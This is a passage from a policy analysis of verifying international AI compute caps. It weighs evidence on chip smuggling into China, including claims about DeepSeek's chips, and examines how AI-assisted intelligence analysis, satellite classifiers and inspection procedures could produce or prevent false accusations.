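Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training could set the program to catch more of it if the regulator accepted more false positives. This is sensible if a flag leads only to a question. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly recommend using compute limits to pick out models that deserve a closer look before anyone decides what to do about them.

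### One site, two readings

Suppose a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is in force, and an analyst is studying an undeclared ten-megawatt building that used to be a cryptocurrency mine. The building recently received liquid-cooling equipment, and a manufacturer sold 4,000 H100s to an unknown company registered at its address.

On the innocent reading, the owner found renting out AI chips more profitable than mining and neglected the paperwork. On the guilty reading, a government laboratory chose the site because its electricity use wouldn't surprise anyone. Both readings fit everything the analyst has seen, but they lead to some different predictions.

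| What the analyst could look for next | If it is a small cloud business | If it is a hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Outside firms that rent chips there | None, or only firms with government links |
| Pattern of work | Many jobs of different sizes | One job on most of the chips for five weeks or more |
| Answer to a query about the missing declaration | Probably a late declaration | Delay, at least until the run is over |
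| Response to an accusation | Denial | Denial |
| Attitude to visitors | Reluctance, to protect customers' data | Reluctance, to protect the project |

The last two rows cannot help, so the analyst starts by looking for customers. Suppose the chance of a hidden project is 10 per cent before this check, and the analyst would find genuine-looking customers 80 per cent of the time if the business were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were a front. Finding some would lower the chance of a hidden project to about 1 per cent, and finding none would raise it to 33 per cent.

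Finding convincing customers should lower the chance of guilt even if half of all hidden projects would have them as part of a deception, though only to about 6 per cent in that case.

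## How many smuggled and hidden AI chips does China have?

China probably has hundreds of thousands of smuggled AI chips, but nobody has a reliable count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so analysts looking for smuggled chips already face many of the problems that monitors of a compute cap would have. But China never agreed to the US restrictions, and selling the chips inside China is legal, so a false accusation here is usually that a company broke American law.

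### The claim about DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek said it spent less than $6 million on training and used only about 2,000 chips. Those figures describe V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chips were 2,048 H800s. The H800 has slower connections between chips than the H100. Nvidia designed it to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell it to China until October 2023.

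Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, gave CNBC a different account: "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He said DeepSeek could not talk about them because of the export controls. He gave no source in the remarks that Fortune (2025) quotes. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously". Scale AI had tested R1 and found it competitive with the top American models, but a better algorithm could explain that as well as a secret stock of chips could. One would also expect DeepSeek's silence about H100s whether or not it had any.

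Nvidia answered that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Nvidia knew what it had sold to China but may not have known what smugglers had resold there.

DeepSeek's figure and Wang's could both be true, because DeepSeek's is the number of chips used in a single training run and Wang's is the number the company supposedly held. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated the holdings in more detail.

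| Chip | DeepSeek's estimated holding | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | From 2024 until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

On this estimate, only the 10,000 H100s must have been obtained in violation of the rules, a fifth of Wang's number. The estimate's H800s, H20s and H100s are all Nvidia Hopper chips, and they total exactly 50,000. Wang may have heard a figure for Hopper chips and repeated it as one for H100s, though this is a guess.

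In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) announced a report on DeepSeek, citing press accounts that the company used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, "some of which" were subject to export controls. The United States had just begun to require a licence for H20s, so a chip that DeepSeek had bought legally in January could be under export controls in April. Readers could easily mistake such chips for smuggled ones.

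Nine months later, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s. His letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes an internal Nvidia report that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. This only weakly confirms DeepSeek's published figure, because Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The committee still maintained that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips, but it had now offered an explanation of V3's efficiency that did not require them.

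The Information, a technology news site, alleged that dealers took servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" described in the story, according to The Decoder.

### Did Chinese companies train models on Blackwell chips?

The United States does not allow Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to be sold to China without a licence. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. Arab News reported that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the chips and claim to have used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to The Standard's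 *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Anyone who accepted this prediction could treat both a lack of traces and a denial as confirmation that DeepSeek had used Blackwells.

Before training begins, a program fills a model with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, reports remnants of these patterns in finished models. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the matches were far too strong to be chance. But the method identifies only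 the chip that created the starting numbers, and a developer could in principle have moved the training to different hardware afterwards.

The official was therefore very probably right about the type of chip, but the public evidence does not show that the chips were in Inner Mongolia. Chinese companies can generally rent Blackwells in other countries without breaking American rules. A rented Blackwell leaves the same pattern as a smuggled one, so the analysis cannot show whether DeepSeek used rented or smuggled chips.

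Lava, an Israeli security firm, reported in October finding 32 of Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

### Smuggled, bought, rented and Chinese-made chips

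Chinese developers get computing power in several ways, only some of which involve smuggling. The figures in the table are Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, except the figure for rented chips.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Position under American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Illegal |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million, including 220,000 from H20s | Legal |
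| Chips rented in other countries | Total unknown | Generally legal |

Chinese companies can also rent substantial computing power abroad. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells, which would provide roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, were going into Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to use. Counting them as smuggled would inflate the smuggling total, but an analyst who looked only at chips inside China would underestimate what ByteDance could train. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, listed remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand alongside smuggling in a speech that Hendrix reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers must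 identify their customers.

Chinese-made chips also complicate the count. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. This gives them a motive to smuggle but does not show that they did, since they could also buy H20s or rent chips abroad. Some developers also use other hardware. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained one large model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in the model.

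### Estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated the number of smuggled chips by extrapolating from reported cases. It modelled smuggling through shell companies that re-export small orders and through cloud companies that buy in bulk as fronts for smugglers. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then projected the 2024 estimate into 2025.

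Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips reported missing or diverted in public allegations, lowered the total to account for errors, and raised it to account for smuggling that nobody had noticed. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and made an allowance for buyers who avoided dealers.

Two newer figures are based on different evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records from China and Malaysia. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cites the firm's own data.

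| Estimate | Period | Result | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Simulation based on reported cases | Unreported smuggling resembles reported smuggling |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projection from the CNAS estimate | The 2024 estimate is sound |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Allegations blended with a model of the market | About a quarter of smuggling has come to light |
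| Epoch AI, customs data | 2024–25 | Over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | Gap between two countries' records | The gap consists of smuggled AI servers |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | SemiAnalysis's data | The firm has traced the chips correctly |

The first three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS, and all three rely on many of the same news stories.

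A simple formula gives nearly the same results as Epoch's first method. If *A* is the number of chips in the allegations, *s* the share of them that really reached China, and *d* the share of all smuggling that has come to light, the total is

$$N=\frac{A\times s}{d}$$

Epoch's list of allegations adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose that half of these reached China.

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Estimated total |
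|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 million |

Epoch's estimate from this method was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Every row uses the same evidence, so the results differ only because of the guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch based its guess partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

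Almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 come from two cases, one involving Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Treating the missing 50,000 as smuggled would repeat the mistake of treating gaps in Iraq's accounts as hidden weapons. Epoch avoids this mistake by allowing that none of them may have gone to China.

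The customs gap has possible innocent explanations too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the servers may not have been for AI, and customs offices can record the same shipment differently if it travels through a third country. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling routes.

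SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to compare. It would power between 0.9 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chips and on how much power goes to other equipment. That range is higher than Epoch's central estimate, but SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of an extra year.

For a compute cap, who holds the chips matters as much as how many there are. At the rate assumed earlier, 290,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about seven weeks if one developer controlled them all. But one Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests that much of the stock is spread across many companies.

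### What have prosecutions proved?

Prosecutors have proved very little of this smuggling in court. The clearest quantity on Epoch's list is 1,776 H100s, from a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global, or about 0.3 per cent of Epoch's central estimate.

The largest case is still an allegation. The Justice Department charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, which allegedly sent them to China. Epoch estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges the front company could not have stored or used most of what it bought, which would be hard for an honest buyer to explain.

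In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million. The link to Nvidia chips came from news reports, not the charges. Even a conviction might show only that the defendants lied to their suppliers, not where the servers went.

The lack of convictions is poor evidence that smuggling is rare, because most of the alleged diversions happened in 2024 and 2025, and such cases take years. Smugglers have also learned to deceive inspectors, so finding the right serial numbers doesn't prove that the original servers are still there. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee about smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

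### Jensen Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he believed people were smuggling computers that contained Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, which he and the company had long denied. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

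The admission deserves more weight than the earlier denials, because Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny smuggling whether or not it was happening. But it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. It also may not be fully independent of the reports that Epoch counted, since Huang said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the news.

Huang was more cautious about Megaspeed itself. He said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips, but Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Huang also said that new computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, which could explain part of the gap in the count. It would not explain why Megaspeed seemed unwilling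 to have the boxes opened, though the company might have been protecting its customers' secrets.

Two days before the hearing, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. By their committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). A witness might answer that way because he knew nothing or because his lawyers had advised caution.

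### Who gains from a high or a low figure?

Nvidia benefits from a low estimate of China's smuggled and hidden chips, because a high one strengthens the case for penalties and for two bills with bipartisan support that would tighten controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. DeepSeek also benefits from a low estimate, which protects its reputation for efficiency and keeps its suppliers out of trouble.

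American AI companies had reason to welcome Wang's figure of 50,000 chips, because they had spent heavily on chips and DeepSeek's success was less embarrassing if it had secretly done the same. CNAS used its estimate to argue that the budget of the agency that enforces the export controls should rise from $191 million to $313 million. Several of the estimates rely partly on claims by Chinese dealers, who may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers.

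Supporters of export controls can cite a high figure for China's smuggled and hidden chips to ask for stricter enforcement, while opponents can cite it as proof that the controls do not work. In 2025 the House committee stressed DeepSeek's restricted chips, and in 2026 it stressed how few chip-hours DeepSeek's V3 had needed, thanks to Nvidia's help. Both times it concluded that the United States should be stricter about selling chips to China.

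### Which claims hold up?

The plea deal and Huang's testimony establish that people have smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Several Chinese companies have almost certainly used Blackwells, but it is less certain that they broke American law to do so.

China plausibly has hundreds of thousands of smuggled and hidden AI chips. The Supermicro indictment, the customs records and the dealers' accounts all support a total of that size, and all three would have to be greatly overstated for the true figure to be only a few thousand. Totals above a million depend much more on assumptions about undetected smuggling. DeepSeek plausibly had some restricted H100s too, perhaps the 10,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated.

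There is little evidence for the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips except Wang's word and the surprising quality of DeepSeek's models. A later calculation makes that quality look less suspicious. Unemployment Labs used V3's size and the amount of training data to calculate that the training run would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek had reported 2,048. The pattern in V3 also matches the Hopper generation, although it doesn't show whether the chips were legal H800s or forbidden H100s. DeepSeek could have owned many more chips than it used for V3, but V3's performance was not good evidence of that.

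## Would AI analysts produce more false accusations?

AI analysts would probably raise more false suspicions than people do, because they can examine far more sites and documents. How many of these became false accusations would depend mainly on how carefully people checked them. AI could also prevent some false accusations. Several mistakes about Iraq happened because the responsible analysts never saw facts that another part of the government already had.

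### What the agencies use AI for

In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). No human took part in writing the report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Some of the projects involved data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

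Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to be part of all the CIA's analytic software within two years. They will draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's analytic standards. He promised that they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But the key judgements are the conclusions that busy readers look at first, and deciding what belongs in them is a large part of an analyst's thinking.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, has an AI system called Maven. It had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). The agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity", but abnormal activity at a data centre may have nothing to do with a treaty.

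Officials have stressed speed. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to do work that now takes analysts days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

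### Searching everywhere

Human analysts have time to study only a few sites closely, so they usually start with those already under suspicion because of a tip or an earlier report. A program can examine every site. With as many as 30,000 data centres to check, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would put about 300 innocent owners under suspicion.

The table compares the two approaches using invented figures. Ten of the 30,000 sites hide a forbidden project, and tips lead analysts to 500 sites, including five of those ten. In both approaches, analysts correctly flag 90 per cent of the examined sites that hide a project and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those that don't.

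| | 500 sites chosen from tips | All 30,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects found, on average | 4.5 | 9 |
| Innocent sites flagged | 5 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 3% |

Searching everywhere finds twice as many hidden projects, which helps a government worried about missed violations. But a smaller share of the resulting flags are right, so an officer used to flags that are right half the time would be seriously mistaken to give the new ones the same weight. For half of its flags to be right, the program could wrongly flag only about three innocent sites in 10,000.

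Repeating the search can produce more false flags. Suppose the program checks new images every month. If its errors fall on sites at random each time, about 11 per cent of innocent sites will be flagged at least once within a year, affecting roughly 3,400 owners. If it misidentifies the same odd-looking buildings every month, the number of owners stays at 300, but each will receive 12 flags, which together are no stronger evidence of a violation than one.

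Collecting more intelligence on a country can also make it look more active. Ellis said the CIA had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology to follow how China and others use AI. Someone who counted reports about Chinese computing before and after could mistake the increase in reporting for a Chinese build-up. Analysts made the same mistake when extra satellite coverage showed them more trucks in Iraq.

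### A satellite classifier for data centres

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is the image-recognition program behind Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that outsiders can mostly spot sites above ten megawatts. It found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centres. Without this number, nobody can tell how likely a flagged building is to be a data centre. A program that flagged every large building with cooling equipment would also find every large data centre. Suppose a search covers 1,000 data centres above ten megawatts and 100,000 other large buildings, and the program finds all the data centres.

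| Other buildings wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9% |

A program can also get a perfect score on a small sample and still make many mistakes in wider use. One that finds only 74 per cent of large sites will find all ten sites in a sample of ten about one time in 20. A program that wrongly flags 3 per cent of ordinary buildings will make no mistakes on a sample of 100 about one time in 20, but across 30,000 ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag about 900.

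Even a correct flag shows only that a building is a data centre, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The program also missed every small cluster, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that a building doesn't hold one. Under the strictest proposed cap, such a search could raise suspicions about large commercial sites while missing a forbidden project in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images only as a first filter that would need support from other evidence.

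Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because they also use satellite images to look for undeclared sites. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure*, Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022) trained a program at Idaho National Laboratory to sort images into nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams, gas power stations and electrical substations. It classified reactors correctly 98 per cent of the time, but sometimes confused them with dams (1 per cent) and substations (2 per cent). If the program mistook 2 per cent of substations for reactors, it would count 1,000 extra reactors in a country with 50,000 substations. Elliott and colleagues called the results encouraging but wanted rigorous testing.

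Low image resolution also causes errors. In a typical commercial satellite image, a car covers one or two pixels, and neither people nor algorithms can label such small objects consistently, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards security information age requires integrated approach*. A program trained on mislabeled images may learn the mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal them.

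A program trained on images from one country may also do badly in another. Epoch AI notes that American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building. A program trained on American data centres might misread Chinese ones, much as seismologists misread Soviet tests when they used a formula calibrated in Nevada.

### Questions that suggest their own answer

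Language models can go along with an assumption in the user's question. If an analyst asks for the signs that a building hides an AI project, the model will probably list some even if the building hides nothing. Every detail in the answer may be accurate, but the answer may still mislead because it leaves out signs of an ordinary business, which the analyst did not ask for.

Worst-case readings are more likely to produce false accusations when the model can read everything. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents at an honest cloud company looks incriminating out of context, perhaps because an engineer joked about hiding servers from the auditors. A model that searches 10,000 documents will find about ten. Almost any company of that size would have produced them, even though together they look like a strong case. They are evidence of guilt only if there are many more than an honest company would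 have, or if one of them describes something an honest company would not do.

An agency could ask a model neutral questions, as British intelligence did with its agents in the Second World War. It could also measure how much the wording matters by giving the model the same 200 files twice, asking first why each site might be violating the agreement and then why it might be complying. Both times, it would also ask for the probability of a violation. If the average was 60 per cent with the first wording and 35 per cent with the second, the difference of 25 percentage points would come entirely from the wording.

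### When several systems agree

A cautious agency might require several AI systems to agree before it treats a site as suspicious. This works well if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose three systems each wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent sites. If their errors are independent, all three will flag one innocent site in 8,000.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of innocent sites have some feature that misleads all three systems, such as a large cooling plant beside a small factory, and that the systems' other errors are independent. Each system still has a 5 per cent error rate, but all three will wrongly flag the same 300 or so innocent sites. An analyst who assumed that all their errors were independent would overstate the evidential strength of their agreement about 80-fold.

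Systems from different companies can share errors because their developers often train them on much of the same public text and imagery. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several companies so that no one company can restrict how the agency uses AI. This might also reduce shared errors, but an agency would have to test whether it did. Having one copy of a model check another copy's report would offer even less protection.

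Different kinds of sensor can also share errors. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and electricity records independent, because a site disguised as an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. Combining the two should therefore catch more cheats, but it does less to protect innocent sites. A bank's data centre, for example, can look suspicious in both because it has cooling equipment and uses electricity steadily.

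### Deferring to the machine

People sometimes accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. Stanislav Petrov avoided this in 1983, but he already distrusted his warning system. An analyst whose software is usually right has less reason to doubt it.

A human reviewer helps only if they have the time and evidence to disagree. An analyst who must review 300 flags in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If every flag concerned a different innocent site, careful reviewers who rejected 90 per cent of them would leave 30 sites under suspicion. Hurried reviewers who rejected only 20 per cent would leave 240, all apparently confirmed as suspicious by a human expert.

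As Heuer warned, first impressions tend to last, so an analyst who starts from an AI's draft may still partly believe its conclusion after finding a mistake in the draft.

The geospatial agency puts a standard notice on products made entirely by AI, stating that the content "has not been touched by human hands" (Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*). It also accredits AI models using formal criteria and documents each one on a standard "model card." It had accredited two when MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* was published. The notice shows that AI made the product, which is useful, but a president deciding whether to accuse another state would also need to know how often similar products had been wrong.

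### What AI could do for an innocent state

Many of the errors about Iraq were failures to find or connect information, and simple software could have caught some of them. A search program could have shown the Army's rocket analysts that the aluminium tubes matched a rocket Iraq had already declared. Another program could have flagged the impossible date in the Niger documents. A database that linked every report to its source could have shown how many came from Curveball, and could have alerted analysts when they started reusing a report from a known fabricator.

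Software could also correct for uneven attention. A program that counted trucks per photograph, rather than trucks in total, might have shown no real increase at the Iraqi depots. Human analysts who already distrust a government may judge its sites more harshly without noticing. An agency can use software to apply the same test to every site, including its allies' sites, and record each score.

AI would also make alternative explanations easier to produce. For every suspicious site, an agency could have one AI system make the best case that a state is cheating and another make the best case that it is complying. In 2002, no group made the best case that Iraq was complying. A model can write such a case in minutes, though somebody still has to read it. But better software would not have changed the CIA's refusal to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied.

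Innocent explanations that are easy to generate can also protect states that did violate a treaty. A capable model could have written a persuasive defence of the Krasnoyarsk radar as a station for tracking satellites. The radar's design and the direction it faced undermined that explanation, so an agency should judge each explanation by how well its predictions match the evidence, not by how well it is written.

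### Scoring a machine's probabilities

An agency can ask an AI system for a numerical probability in every case and compare the numbers with what inspectors later find. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there was not:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a system gives each of 100 sites a 90 per cent chance of a violation, and inspectors find violations at 30. Its score is 0.57. If it had given each site a 30 per cent chance, its score would have been 0.21. The agency can correct for this by treating the system's "90 per cent" as 30 per cent. It could do the same with a human analyst, but few analysts judge enough similar cases for anyone to calculate the correction.

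A system must be well calibrated and also give higher probabilities to sites with violations than to sites without them. If it gave every site the same probability, equal to the base rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding violations.

Testing either quality is hard for secret programmes. Inspectors mostly visit suspicious sites, so the agency learns little about the violations its system rated as unlikely. A good record of forecasting elections or company profits may not carry over to hidden data centres. The Canadian analysts' good record also came from events whose outcomes people could check. Famous historical cases are poor tests too. A current model's training data almost certainly includes the finding that Iraq had no stockpiles, so the model could give the right answer about 2002 without reasoning well. When the developer replaces the model, the agency has to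 measure the new version's errors.

### Fabricated images and documents

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will "flood the information environment with disinformation and noise" and argues that this will make human spies more important. But human sources can lie too, as Curveball did, and AI could produce fake photographs and documents to support their stories.

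Suppose an anonymous source sends an analyst a photograph said to show racks of AI chips in a secret facility. The analyst puts the prior odds that the facility exists at 1 to 99, and thinks that if it does exist, there is an 80 per cent chance such a photograph would turn up.

| Chance of receiving such a photograph if there is no facility | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the facility exists |
|---|---|---|
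| 1%, when fakes are difficult | 80 | 45% |
| 20%, when fakes are easy | 4 | 4% |

An analyst who trusted photographs as much as when they were hard to fake would be making a worst-case reading. A third country that wanted two rivals to quarrel could exploit this with fake photographs. It might also interfere with the monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone could falsify a chip's reported location by tampering with the chip or sending it false GPS signals. They are concerned with cheats who hide chips, but an outsider could use the same methods to make an honest state's chips seem to have moved.

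Fakes also make real violations easier to deny, since a guilty government can dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated. A date with the wrong weekday helped expose the Niger forgery. A forger with a language model could easily avoid such a mistake, so the absence of obvious errors is now weaker evidence that a document is real. An agency has much better grounds to trust an image from its own satellite than one from a stranger.

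### Can the accused state contest the finding?

A government accused on the basis of an AI system's score may be unable to rebut the accusation. The accuser would probably keep the system and its training data secret, because publishing them would show a cheat how to avoid detection. Elliott and colleagues favour methods that show which parts of an image led the system to its result. These could reveal that it had relied on an irrelevant feature, such as a car park, but if it had relied on a relevant one, such as a cooling tower, they would not prove that its reasoning was sound.

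At monitored sites, the two sides could share the evidence without revealing all of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the data passing between AI chips. The monitoring state would receive only hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, while the operator kept the data. It could later choose random samples to check in a sealed computing environment, and different computers would repeat the calculations to expose faults or tampering. An accused state could then point to records that neither side could have secretly changed.

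Even this system would produce false alarms. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Under the proposal, the system would screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened five million a day and one check in a million failed for an innocent reason, there would be about 1,800 false alarms a year. Treating every one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off a real violation as an error. The proposal therefore calls for tests to learn what typical false alarms look like before anyone relies on the system.

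None of this helps when the analysis of satellite images or intercepted messages is secret. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could examine sensitive methods and publish only its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. He also warns that better analysis may make states less willing to share information. Records that seem harmless now might let a future AI system work out a laboratory's research schedule or a military's computing reserves. If governments respond by disclosing less, even a very accurate system will have only ambiguous evidence.

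## How can a suspicion be tested before anyone acts on it?

Governments can ask a suspected state for an explanation, request its records or send inspectors. Arms agreements have long provided for all three, but states have seldom used the strongest procedures.

| Procedure | Trigger | Time | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private commissions (SALT, New START) | A complaint by either side | No deadline | Both sides together | Settled several technical disputes, but not Krasnoyarsk |
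| Special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency | The agency finds a state's information inadequate | No fixed deadline | The agency, backed by its board, but the state controls entry | Romania accepted in 1992, North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A request by any member | About nine days at most | The accuser, unless three-quarters of the council objects | Unused |

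### Commissions and inspections

The SALT agreements of 1972 led to a Standing Consultative Commission of American and Soviet officials. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold forbidden missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control posts, and the Americans eventually accepted this. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. The commission met in private, so neither government had to back down publicly in these disputes.

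A commission of two equal sides cannot settle anything if one side refuses. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar commission and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues rated the verification rules of 31 agreements and placed New START second, with 57 points out of 100. But the score covers only the written rules. In 2022 Russia stopped admitting American inspectors and postponed a meeting of the commission, and the treaty gave the United States no way to compel Russia to admit the inspectors or hold the meeting.

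The International Atomic Energy Agency can demand a special inspection if a state's declarations leave serious questions unanswered. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, about seven weeks after the request. Without the inspection, the agency could not establish how much plutonium the country had made.

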